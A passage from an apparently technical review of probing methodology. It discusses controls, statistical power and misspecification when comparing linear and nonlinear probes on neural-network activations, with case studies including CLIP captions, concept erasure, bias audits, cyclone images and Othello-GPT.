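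To see whether the answers were present in another form, Nadaf trained an MLP with 1,024 hidden units to rank the model's whole vocabulary. The score was the share of test cases in which the right word ranked in the top ten. Nadaf reserved a fifth of the inputs for the test set and trained a second MLP on randomly reassigned answers as a control. A combination counted as decodable if its best layer scored at least 0.10 and beat the control by at least 0.05.

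On object colours, the MLP scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models, but it scored between 0.88 and 0.99 in the control with reassigned colours. The task has only about eight colours, so an MLP that ignores the object and lists the common colours will nearly always include the right one. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted all six combinations as decodable.

The control means these scores can't count as evidence, but it doesn't show that the colours are missing from the activations. In three of the six models, the control scored above 0.95, so even a perfect score on the real colours couldn't have beaten it by 0.05. Nadaf still counts one of these three, the instruction-tuned Mistral model, among five combinations whose answers are "invisible to every decoder". Scoring only the top-ranked answer would have left room for the real colours to score higher than the control. Each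 test set also has only 17 objects (a fifth of 85), so one object changes the score by 0.059, which is more than the required margin.

The MLP passed in the other five of the 10 combinations. Its strongest result is for the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where it scored 0.912 against 0.346 for the control and 0.081 for the logit lens. The test words were new, so the MLP can't have memorised their letters. Its weakest result is for capitals in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where it scored 0.118, or about two of 18 test countries. Nadaf concludes that these five answers are encoded nonlinearly. But Nadaf didn't test a linear probe trained on the answers, which might have done just as well.

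Testing on new inputs also has a drawback when every input has its own answer. Each verb has its own past tense, so most test answers never appear among the training labels, and a newly trained MLP cannot learn them. In the base Mistral model, the MLP scored 0.000 on past tenses while the logit lens scored 1.000, so this kind of failure is not evidence that the information is missing.

### An untrained network

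Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the network with a copy that has random weights. If the reference predicts the labels equally well from the copy, the network's training contributed nothing that the reference needed. Researchers probing a language model trained on Othello moves used an untrained copy for this reason. This control can expose false alarms that a control with arbitrary labels can miss, because a reference may be able to compute a real property from a random mixture of the input's features even if it can't memorise arbitrary labels.

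An untrained network can be a hard baseline to beat, because wide random layers already make many properties linearly decodable. Comparing both probes' scores on the trained and untrained networks is therefore more informative than comparing only the gaps between the probes, which can mislead. Suppose training raises the linear probe's AUC from 0.60 to 0.90 and the reference's from 0.92 to 0.95. The gap shrinks from 0.32 to 0.05 because training has put the property into a nearly linear form.

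The result is harder to interpret if the reference model fails on the untrained copy. Random weights can leave the relevant features with very little variance, so the reference may fail for lack of training data, and it needs separate tuning for the copy. Even if it does clearly better on the trained network, that shows only that training supplied something useful. In the same-country case, the trained network might represent the country of each name without comparing the two countries.

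### The same probes on plain input features

A researcher can also train both probes on a simple description of the input, such as word counts or raw pixels. If the nonlinear reference does as well on this description as on the activations, it can do that well without the network.

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, used word counts to study how vision-language models represent captions. They generated captions from annotated photographs and changed one word or phrase in each, such as "on" to "beneath". They trained a probe to name the relation in the original captions and tested it on the edited ones. The score is the share of edited captions for which the probe names the new relation, minus the share expected by chance. With 16 relations, the maximum score is 0.938.

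At the last layer of the text encoder in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, the linear probe scored 0.070 on spatial relations. The same kind of probe on plain word counts scored 0.372. (Both numbers are averages over five splits of the data.) For colours, the activations did almost as well as the word counts, 0.312 against 0.332. Garg and Shani also tried an MLP on one of the splits, with these results for spatial relations:

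| Trained on | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Activations at the last layer | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

Some trace of the caption's words in the activations is enough to explain the gap of 0.169 at layer 2. The same MLP scores 0.218 on word counts, which record only which words occur and how often. The linear probe does predict poorly at layer 2, but it would be a false alarm to conclude from the gap that the network has worked out the spatial relation and encoded it nonlinearly.

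At the last layer, the MLP scored only 0.086 even though the edited word is in the caption, so a flexible reference does not always succeed on information that the input determines. Garg and Shani conclude that the single vector CLIP uses to summarise a caption has largely lost the relation. A linear probe on the activations at the relation word itself scored 0.930, which gives their conclusion some support. The MLP's failure is weaker evidence, because the same MLP also trailed the linear probe by 0.141 on word counts and is evidently not a strong reference for this kind of data.

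Word counts are a fair baseline only for properties that don't depend on word order. For properties that do, the researcher can give the reference model the word at each position. The baseline should always use the same type of reference model and the same number of training cases as the test on the activations. Otherwise, a large language model trained on the raw text could match almost any result from the activations, as one would expect from the data-processing inequality.

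Researchers can sometimes build the control into the dataset. Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in 1,280 captions, so that "cat on mat" became "mat on cat". The swap doesn't change the word counts, so any probe that uses only word counts is right 50% of the time. A linear probe on CLIP's last layer told original from swapped captions with 57.4% accuracy (95% confidence interval 53.5 to 61.0). Even this small advantage may come from plausibility rather than word order, because the original caption is usually the more plausible one.

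### Controls for the same-country case

The hypothetical results below show how a researcher could combine these controls in the same-country case. In every row except the first, the training and test sets share no names.

| Trained on | Linear AUC | Reference AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The layer, with names shared between training and test | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| The layer, with new names | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| A separate code for each name | 0.50 | 0.50 |
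| The same layer of an untrained network | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Two vectors, from separate sentences with one name each | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The reference model still scores 0.93 on new names, so it can't rely on a memorised list of names. It fails on arbitrary name codes and nearly fails on the untrained network, so the trained network must supply information about where each name comes from.

The bottom row tests whether the reference's score depends on the network comparing the two people. The researcher puts each name in its own sentence, runs the network on each sentence separately and joins the two activation vectors. The network can't have compared the names, because it never processes them together, yet the reference does almost as well as before. The researcher could conclude that the layer represents each person's country, but would have no evidence that it represents whether the countries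 match. A score of 0.60 in that row would have suggested that it does.

### Removing a concept and testing what is left

Researchers sometimes remove a known feature, such as a person's gender, from the activations and study what remains. Linear removal is designed to stop any linear probe from recovering the feature, but a nonlinear model may still recover it. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by extending linear removal to kernel models. They could stop a chosen kernel from predicting a concept, but other nonlinear models could still predict it. A nonlinear check that finds nothing therefore shows only that the removal worked against the kind of model used.

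The dispute over how to interpret a nonlinear model's success comes up again in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*. To remove chemical composition linearly, the study regressed each activation on six features of a molecule (the shares of five elements and the number of atoms) and subtracted the prediction. Boosted trees still predicted average atomic mass from the residuals with an $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.95. Ridge regression failed on the same residuals, and apart from sampling error it had to, because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element shares and the subtraction leaves the activations uncorrelated with every such sum.

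The paper treats the trees' scores as an artefact, on the grounds that trees have enough capacity to reconstruct the removed signal. The data-processing objection supports this view. The activations have between 128 and 1,008 dimensions, so subtracting a linear function of six features probably leaves each molecule identifiable, and a flexible model can then recover the composition from the remaining activations.

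The subtraction itself can even add information. Suppose that molecules contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 oxygen atoms equally often, and that one activation records only whether there are at least two:

| Oxygen atoms | Activation | Linear prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The original activation separates the molecules into two groups, which is enough to predict the number of oxygen atoms with an $R^2$ of 0.8. The residual is uncorrelated with that number, so a linear probe on the residual has an $R^2$ of 0. But the residual takes a different value for each number of oxygen atoms, so a tree with three thresholds can predict the number perfectly. The residual can contain more information about the number than the activation does without contradicting the data-processing inequality, because the researcher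 computed the residual from both the activation and the molecule's composition.

Real activations also vary for many other reasons, which would weaken the effect, and the paper's results don't show how much the effect contributed to the trees' scores. LEACE, a method Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the problem by computing the new activations from the old ones alone. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* used LEACE to check its ranking of the networks, which stayed the same for three of the four properties. Running the trees after LEACE would show how much of their success came from the subtraction.

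The opposite reading is that the linear removal failed. This is correct if the claim is that composition is gone from the activations, whether the remaining information survived the subtraction or was created by it. For example, someone who linearly removes gender from activations and passes them to a neural network can't assume that the network can't use gender. The tree results don't test the narrower claim that linear probes can't recover composition, which holds by construction. They also can't establish that the original network stored composition nonlinearly.

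The failure affects one of the paper's conclusions. The paper used the residuals from a network called ANI-2x to predict the energy gap between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals. A linear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.276 and an MLP had 0.784, which the paper describes as a sign of rich geometric information in a nonlinear form. But a linear function of composition alone explains 0.389 of the variance in this property. If the residuals were independent of composition, no model could explain more than the remaining 0.611. The MLP's score exceeds that limit by 0.17, so at least that much of it must come from composition.

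This problem can also affect linear probes. If the energy gap depends on the square of an element's share and the residuals still contain that square, a linear probe will use it and the researcher will count it as geometry. The paper lists this as a limitation.

The study also includes a test that doesn't depend on removing composition from the activations. It used 38,784 pairs of structural isomers, which are molecules with the same formula but different arrangements of atoms, and trained a logistic regression to pick the molecule in each pair with the larger energy gap. Accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 94.6% across seven networks, against 52.5% for the part of the activations that composition predicts. Because both molecules in a pair have the same composition, leftover traces of it can't help tell them apart. A researcher could therefore fit trees or a neural network to such pairs without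 the leak that inflated the other scores.

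## Missed errors and the power of the test

A reference model can also fail to beat a linear probe that is badly misspecified. A null result therefore means little unless we know the power of the comparison, the probability that it detects a misspecification of a given size.

### Why a reference can find nothing

The most common cause of missed errors is probably too little training data. Suppose that doubling the training set from 2,000 to 4,000 cases lowers the linear probe's loss from 0.44 to 0.42 and the reference's from 0.50 to 0.42. The gap at 4,000 cases is zero, but the reference is improving four times as fast and would probably have the lower loss at 8,000. Researchers who plot a learning curve only for the linear probe will miss this.

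More data doesn't help if the reference model comes from the wrong family, such as a quadratic model used to separate odd from even months on a circle. Some properties also need a model of a particular form. As Lee and Kondor point out, probes for sentence structure already use a quadratic geometry, predicting the distance between two words in a parse tree from the squared distance between their activations. A tree ensemble would have to approximate that distance with thresholds on single activations and could easily miss the relationship.

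Noise in the activations weakens interactions more than it weakens separate effects. Suppose the activations can predict only half the variance of each of two independent features. A term in one feature keeps half of its explainable variance, but the product of the two keeps only a quarter, because the fractions multiply. A product of ten such features keeps only about 0.1%. Strictly speaking, the reference misses nothing here, because the noise has turned misspecification into irreducible error. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the property itself depends linearly on the features.

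### Parity

Training sometimes fails to find the right function even when the activations determine the property and the reference model's family contains that function. The standard example is parity, which is whether an odd number of bits in a set equal 1. For two bits, parity is exclusive-or.

Suppose a layer holds 100 independent binary features and the label is the parity of two of them. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and a small network will usually find the right one from the 3,200 training sentences of the same-country case. If the label is the parity of ten features, there are about 17 trillion possible sets. A network with ten hidden units can still compute the answer by counting the ones and alternating its output between 0 and 1 as the count rises. But any nine of the ten features give no information about the label, so a partly correct solution is no better than guessing, and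 gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, has almost no signal to guide it. Both the linear probe and the network will probably stay at an AUC of 0.5, so the gap between them will be zero even though the probe is as misspecified as it can be.

The training data are sufficient in principle. Without label noise, someone who knew the label was a parity could find the right set from little more than 100 cases by solving linear equations modulo 2. General-purpose reference models don't use this method, and it fails once some labels are wrong. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applies to probes the more general limit that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a neural network can represent some functions that it can't learn from any feasible number of examples.

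A linear probe can easily read parity once the network has computed it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), linear probes on networks performing a parity task reached accuracies of 0.9997 to 1.000. So a reference model that misses a ten-bit parity is wrong about the misspecification, but it may not mislead a researcher who only wants to know what the network has computed.

### Signal purity and curvature

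In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) treat probing as a problem of statistical power. Their example is an auditor who tests whether a language model's activations carry information about gender. The probe has an AUC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on a corpus where seven in ten sentences mention no group, and 0.55 on a smaller sample with even fewer mentions. An AUC of 0.55 could mean that the model is unbiased or that the audit is too weak.

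In their model, a share $\alpha$ of the sentences, called the purity, contains a marker of the group. The activations of marked sentences form two normally distributed clusters of the same shape, with centres $s$ standard deviations apart (a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlated activations). Neutral sentences form a third cluster halfway between them, and their labels are random. The best possible AUC is then

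$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha) = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover the cases where both, one or neither of a random positive and a random negative sentence have a marker. If the clusters are far apart and $\alpha = 0.3$, the terms are 0.09, 0.42 and 0.245, for a total of 0.755.

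Hai and Li prove that no classifier can exceed this value, because the probability of a positive label always rises with the same weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe that fails to beat the linear one has therefore not missed an error. But the proof covers only the ranking of cases, and a comparison scored by log loss could still show a gap. Logistic regression is misspecified under log loss because the log-odds are nearly flat around the neutral cluster and rise more steeply beyond it.

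Their second mechanism is curvature. If the two groups lie on a sphere of curvature $\kappa$, which has radius $1/\sqrt\kappa$, a linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between them. For centres a distance $r$ apart along the surface, the straight-line distance is

$$c(r) = \frac{2}{\sqrt\kappa}\sin\!\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa\, r}{2}\right) \le \frac{2}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

The linear AUC is therefore at most about $\Phi\big(\sqrt2/(\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma_w)\big)$, where $\sigma_w$ is the spread within each group along the line between the centres. A nonlinear probe that measured distance along the surface could in theory exceed this limit.

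Hai and Li tested the purity formula on six language models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B) with markers of gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a marker, the linear AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and marker type. With 300 sentences and a purity of 0.3, it was between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted 0.755. They attribute the shortfall of 0.03 to 0.08 to estimation error from the limited training data.

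### False positives in cross-validated tests

Comparing the power of two tests is fair only if they have the same false-positive rate, and cross-validation makes that rate hard to control. Hai and Li scored each probe with five-fold cross-validation and repeated this with five random splits. To measure their test's false-positive rate, they ran the whole procedure on pure noise features, usually 1,000 times per setting.

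For a single held-out set with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of exactly

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+n_-}},$$

or 0.033 for 300 balanced cases. The table shows what happens when a researcher applies this formula to cross-validated scores. All three tests aim for a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Standard error used | AUC needed with 300 cases | Actual false-positive rate |
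|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_0/\sqrt5$, treating the five splits as independent | 0.525 | 22–32% |
| $\sigma_0$ | 0.555 | 7–11% |
| $1.4\,\sigma_0$, after calibration | 0.577 | 2–4% |

The five splits reuse the same 300 sentences, so averaging them adds little independent information. The plain $\sigma_0$ is also too small, because the probes for different folds share training labels. This sharing raised the actual standard deviation by 17 to 31%, and Hai and Li chose the factor of 1.4 to cover the largest increase with some margin. Even the calibrated test failed, with a false-positive rate of 12%, in a setting that deliberately included duplicate sentences. Across families of 24 uncalibrated tests, the chance of at least one false positive was 83 to 95%. Calibration and a Bonferroni correction together cut it to 3% or less.

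The correction has a cost in power. To detect an AUC of $A$ on a single held-out set, a researcher needs about

$$n \ge \frac{(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})^2}{3\,(A-0.5)^2}$$

test cases, where $\delta$ is the false-positive rate, $1-\gamma$ is the power and $z$ denotes normal quantiles. With widely separated clusters and a purity of 0.1, the best AUC is 0.595, so a 5% test with 80% power needs about 230 cases. The calibrated cross-validated test needs nearly twice as many, about 450. These figures assume the best possible probe. In simulations with fitted probes, the purity needed for detection was about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum.

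These tests check whether one probe beats chance. Testing a cross-validated gap between two probes would need a separate calibration, but treating repeated splits as independent would be just as serious a mistake there.

### Kernel and neural-network probes in 72 settings

Hai and Li then used the real activations to compare the linear probe with two nonlinear ones: a support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, both with fixed hyperparameters. They compared the probes on all 72 combinations of the six models, the four group categories and three purities (0.1, 0.3 and 1), each with 300 sentences.

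| | Linear | Kernel | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AUC difference from the linear probe | – | −0.068 | −0.015 |
| Settings with a gain above 0.005 | – | 0 | 4 |
| Settings where the probe beat chance (calibrated test) | 69 | 46 | 53 |

The largest gain was 0.035, for religion. All four gains came at a purity of 0.3, and three of them were on BERT, whose linear probes fell furthest short of the purity formula's predictions. The gains most likely arose because the network partly avoided the linear probe's estimation error. A better penalty might also have reduced that error, since Hai and Li kept the linear probe's penalty fixed too.

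These results are weaker evidence against nonlinear probes than they seem. In 24 of the 72 settings, every sentence had a marker, so the linear AUC was already about 1 and left no room for a gain. In the other 48, the nonlinear probes had very little training data. Each fold had 240 training sentences, and at a purity of 0.1 only about 24 of them contained a marker. Even on the smallest models, with 768 activations, the neural network had 49,281 parameters to fit.

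The comparison also lacks a positive control, a case with a known nonlinear dependence that a sound test should find. Without one, we can't tell from the table whether these kernel and neural-network probes would have detected even a strong nonlinear code from 300 sentences.

### An oracle on a sphere

The curvature simulation could have served as a positive control. Hai and Li placed two groups on spheres of known curvature, added noise in every direction and scored the probes on 2,000 test cases. They also built an oracle that was given the sphere and both centres. It projected each noisy point back onto the sphere and compared the projected point's distances along the surface to the two centres.

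The oracle gained almost nothing. With a curvature of 4 and centres 1.5 apart along the surface, its AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe. The kernel and neural-network probes did no better than the linear one wherever the theory predicted an appreciable gain. The abstract says that these probes confirm that the ceiling is specific to linear probes, but the results show the same ceiling for all of them.

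Hai and Li explain that noise in every direction destroys the information about position on the sphere. By their formula, an AUC of 0.933 implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.47, nearly as large as the sphere's radius of 0.5. Noise this large moves a typical point so far that projecting it back onto the sphere recovers little of its original position.

A simpler explanation is that the best rule for separating the two groups is nearly linear, because each group is a compact cluster with the same noise in all directions, which makes both close to normal distributions of the same shape. Curvature has shortened the straight-line distance between the groups, which raises the irreducible error but creates almost no misspecification. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether a nonlinear probe can detect misspecification. Four clusters placed around the sphere with alternating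 labels would have tested this, because no linear probe can separate the two labels.

### Rescue or diagnosis

Hai and Li advise researchers to use nonlinear probes only for diagnosis, not to rescue a weak audit. They say that if a nonlinear probe outperforms the linear probe, the linear probe is performing worse than the purity formula predicts.

The losses they measured surely depend on having only 300 sentences and on leaving the nonlinear probes untuned. With ten times as many sentences, the medians of −0.068 and −0.015 would probably move much closer to zero. They would be unlikely to turn into large gains, though, because the linear probe would also move towards the ceiling of 0.755. For properties that fit the purity model, the advice should therefore hold at any sample size. (The theory allows small exceptions where the neutral cluster is off-centre, as it was for religion in two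 of the GPT-2 models.)

It doesn't carry over to other properties. In the same-country case, a linear probe would stay near 0.5 however many sentences the researcher collected, and only a nonlinear probe could detect the information. A researcher with 300 sentences might find nothing with either probe, and the right response would be to collect more data and try the nonlinear probe again.

A diagnosis in their sense also differs from a test for misspecification. The best ranking in the purity model is linear, so a gap in AUC can only come from the linear probe's estimation error, and a researcher should respond by improving the probe's fit. Outside the purity model, a gap that remains after the fit is improved is evidence of misspecification.

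### Measuring power with a planted interaction

A researcher can measure a reference model's power by keeping the real activations and replacing the labels with ones that depend on the activations in a known, nonlinear way. The design below is a proposal, not a published protocol for probes. Its closest precedent is a simulation by Janková and colleagues, who planted squared and product terms in a simulation based on gene-expression data. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* contains an unintended version of this test, in which boosted trees recovered a signal that the researchers had hidden only from linear probes.

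1. Choose two directions in the activations. For each case, let $a$ be +1 if its activation vector lies above the median along the first direction and −1 if it lies below, and define $b$ in the same way for the second.
2. Draw a new label for each case with probability $P(y=1 \mid h) = \tfrac12(1+\rho\,ab)$, where the strength $\rho$ runs from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (exclusive-or without noise).
3. Run the complete comparison on the new labels, with the same split, tuning, stopping rule and test for a gap as for the real labels.
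4. Repeat this with new random labels, perhaps 50 times for each of several strengths, and record how often the test finds a gap.
5. Report the smallest strength that the test detects in at least 80% of runs.

If $a$ and $b$ are equally likely to agree and disagree, the best possible AUC on these labels is $0.5 + \rho/2$. Hypothetical results for a dataset of 4,000 sentences might look like this:

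| Strength $\rho$ | Best possible AUC | Share of runs with a detected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 34% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 100% |

A null result on the real labels would then be good evidence against an interaction of this kind that adds 0.20 AUC, but hardly any evidence against one that adds 0.05. The top row also serves as a negative control.

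The linear probe may score above 0.5 on planted labels, because other activations in a wide layer can encode the product $ab$ linearly. The researcher therefore has to measure how much of the planted signal a linear probe can recover and count only the rest as misspecification. This is easier with planted labels than with real ones, because the researcher can compute a planted label for any text without an annotator, and so can fit the linear probe to hundreds of thousands of cases.

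The result also depends on the chosen directions. A product of the two directions with the most variance is easy to find, but a real interaction may involve features with very little variance. A sensible control would use several kinds of direction, including the directions found by linear probes for related properties. For the same-country case, the researcher should also plant a sum of many products, because the real property has that form.

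If the real property has a strong linear part, the planted label should have one too. The researcher can add an interaction to the fitted linear probe's log-odds, so that the planted label has log-odds $\hat w^\top h + \hat b + \beta\,ab$, where $\beta$ sets the interaction's strength. This tests whether the reference model can detect the interaction alongside a linear signal like the one in the real data.

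The computation is practical for small references. Nadaf trained 1,272 MLP probes in about 50 minutes on one modern GPU. Fifty draws at five strengths would require 250 runs of the comparison, or a few thousand fits with tuning.

### Null comparisons on cyclone images

Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, use a null of this kind to defend a conclusion about vision models. They built TC-Bench, a dataset of satellite images of tropical cyclones, and trained linear probes to predict each storm's central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. The probes made larger errors on intense storms, those with pressures below 980 hectopascals (hPa), than on moderate ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models' activations lose physical detail in intense storms.

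To check whether the linear probes were too weak, the researchers trained two nonlinear probes on the activations of DINOv3-base, the model that did best with linear probes. The table gives the mean absolute error divided by the standard deviation of pressure.

| Reference | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP | 0.382 ± 0.021 | 0.473 ± 0.033 |
| Small Transformer | 0.284 ± 0.020 | 0.503 ± 0.022 |

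The description doesn't give the width of either network. The balanced dataset for the linear probes had 53,200 samples, so lack of data is less of a concern than in the bias audit. Both reference models still did worse on intense storms, and Yao and colleagues reasonably infer that the linear readout isn't the whole explanation.

The missing detail could still be in the activations. The two references' errors differ by 0.098 on moderate storms, so the MLP's error there is at least that far above the best possible, assuming both references had the same activations as input. On intense storms, the Transformer's error is at least 0.030 above the best possible. Neither reference is reliably close to the best possible error, and Yao and colleagues report no positive control to show how strong a nonlinear code for pressure must be for these networks to find it. They also don't claim that nonlinear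 probes can never recover the information.

They do report a different control, a network trained from scratch on the images. Its error on intense storms was about 0.4, so the images still contain information about pressure. (This error may not be exactly comparable, because they divided it by the standard deviation of the network's own evaluation set.) The control doesn't test whether the references can decode the activations.

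Part of the difference in probe error between moderate and intense storms may come from the range of pressures in each group rather than from the vision models. Pressures in the dataset run from 872 to 1,024 hPa, with the intense group spanning 108 hPa and the moderate group only 44. Any imperfect probe will tend to make larger absolute errors over a wider range. The stronger evidence for lost detail is that the effective number of directions in which activations varied was about 60% lower for intense storms, though even this shows only that the detail would be harder to decode.

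### A null that cannot support its conclusion

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied language models that fail to recognise logical contradictions. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. For a small Llama model, the linear probe was wrong 0.75% of the time in early layers and 86.1% of the time in late ones. An MLP with 128 hidden units was wrong 83.4% of the time in late layers, and they say this result rules out nonlinear recoverability.

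A yes-or-no classifier that is wrong 86.1% of the time becomes 86.1% accurate if its answers are reversed. The model answered about 70% of the main dataset correctly, so a probe that always gave the same answer could be wrong at most 70% of the time on data with the same mix of correct and incorrect answers. Unless the mix was very different, the late layers contain the information, and even a linear probe can recover it.

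The high error arose because Yuan and Vlachos trained the linear probe on early-layer activations and tested it on late-layer ones. This measures whether a probe transfers between layers, not whether the late layers encode the property. Their appendix describes the MLP as trained on late-layer activations, but a working classifier trained and tested on the same kind of data should not be wrong 83% of the time. They also report a 97.3% error for a DeepSeek model's early layers, so the labels or the scoring may have a more basic problem.

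The paper reports no positive control, so this null result gives no evidence about whether a suitable nonlinear probe could decode the late layers. It would be useful to train both probes on late-layer activations and test them on held-out cases from the same layers. The paper's main finding doesn't depend on the MLP, since it concerns the effect of adding a vector to the activations. The vector that appeared to repair the Llama model's failure on contradictions also cut the model's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on logical rules it already handled well.

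### Partial evidence of power

Some papers contain evidence of the test's power without using a planted label. *Refit the Probe* reports that a one-hidden-layer probe scored 0.525 where a linear probe scored 0.560, and concludes that the poor linear result isn't an artefact of linearity. The study included negative controls with shuffled labels but did not test a planted interaction. On other networks in the study, however, the nonlinear probe scored higher than the linear one, for example 0.852 against 0.804. The nonlinear probe could therefore detect something that the fitted linear probe missed, though this may have been only the linear probe's estimation error.

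*Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (2026) offers similar evidence from chemistry. It used linear and MLP probes to predict which compounds affect cells without being toxic. On one dataset, the MLP scored 0.56 to 0.57 on all three sets of compound features, about the same as the linear probe. On another, the same type of MLP raised the AUC for features from CLOOME, a pretrained model, from 0.549 to 0.607. The null result on the first dataset is more credible because the method found a gain on the second. But the datasets differ in their compounds and splits, so the MLP may not have the same power on both. Planting an interaction in the first dataset would directly measure the MLP's power there.

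## Finding the cause of a gap

When a powerful enough reference has revealed a gap and the negative controls have ruled out a false alarm, a researcher knows that the linear probe is wrong for its data, but not why. In the same-country case, the gap of 0.45 AUC would look the same whether the property depended on a product of two features, on the distance from some centre, or on a variable the researcher hasn't thought of. The researcher needs to know the cause to choose a fix. If the labels mix what the layer stores with another variable, the researcher can recode them. Otherwise, the researcher has to add the missing nonlinear term to the probe.

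### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as "D3", not the board or the rules. Its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version on data that excluded every game opening on C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the low error rate.

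They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from a layer's 512 activations. The table gives error rates at layer 7, including those for an untrained copy and for a model trained on about 110,000 championship games.

| Network | Linear probe | MLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% | 2.5 points |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% | 12.4 points |
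| Trained on random games | 22.2% | 1.7% | 20.5 points |

The MLP gains little on the untrained copy, so it isn't simply computing the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

This gap could have arisen because the network stored each square's colour nonlinearly, or because it stored simpler quantities linearly and the MLP computed the colour from them. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah correctly predicted a linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, expected a nonlinear one.

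### Relative colour and whose turn it is

Nanda got the decisive clue from a single neuron. On odd moves it responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even moves it responded to the same squares with the colours reversed. Black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases the neuron detected an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the mover's own on E2. Nanda then trained one linear probe on odd moves only and another on even moves only. Both worked almost perfectly, and their directions were nearly opposite.

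For an occupied square, let $s$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's absolute colour, with +1 for black, is then

$$c = s\,t.$$

Colour $c$ is therefore the exclusive-or of relative colour $s$ and whose turn it is, $t$. Turns alternate, so $t$ takes each value about half the time, and $s$ alone is almost useless for predicting $c$. Within the odd moves, $t$ is constant, so $c$ is linear in $s$. Suppose the best linear weights are $w$ on black's turns and $-w$ on white's, and the activations have the same mean and covariance on both. The best weights for the pooled data are then the average of $w$ and $-w$, which is zero.

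A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. On average over a game, about 46% of squares are empty. A probe that recognises all of these and guesses the colour of the rest should have an accuracy of $0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73$. The published accuracies for linear black-and-white probes are mostly around 0.75, so this explains nearly all of their accuracy.

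Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled every square as mine, yours or empty from the viewpoint of the player about to move. At the best layer, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the new labels and 74.8% on the old ones, on which the MLP had reached 98.7%. Nanda speculates that the MLP had learned to extract relative colour and whose turn it was, and then to combine them. This would explain why such a simple MLP worked so well, but the case for the recoding doesn't depend on it.

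Their own untrained baseline is less useful, because something probably went wrong in fitting or applying it. It scores only 34 to 37%, which is lower than always answering "empty" would score and well below the roughly 72% that Li and colleagues' linear probes got from an untrained network.

Other evidence suggests that the network itself uses relative colour. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the components that carry information between positions) that attend only to the mover's own past moves, or only to the opponent's. When they added a probe direction to the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions had an average of 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

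The original result is still correct after the recoding. Absolute colour is a nonlinear function of these activations, so a linear probe for it is misspecified. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has no linear code for the board.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes the same pattern in chess models, where earlier linear probes worked for "mine" and "yours" but not for "white" and "black". The paper's own measurements use only the full stops in the written game record, where it is always white's turn. "Mine" always means "white" there, so the two codings are identical and a linear probe should succeed with either. A researcher who sampled only these positions would not discover that absolute colour is misspecified in the rest of the game.

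The risk of recoding is that a researcher who tries enough versions of a label may eventually find one that a linear probe predicts well. The Othello recoding is convincing because it adds only one bit, which comes from the game record, not the activations. The same bit fixes the probes for all 64 squares. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found linear board representations in Othello models, generally stronger in later layers of the deeper models.

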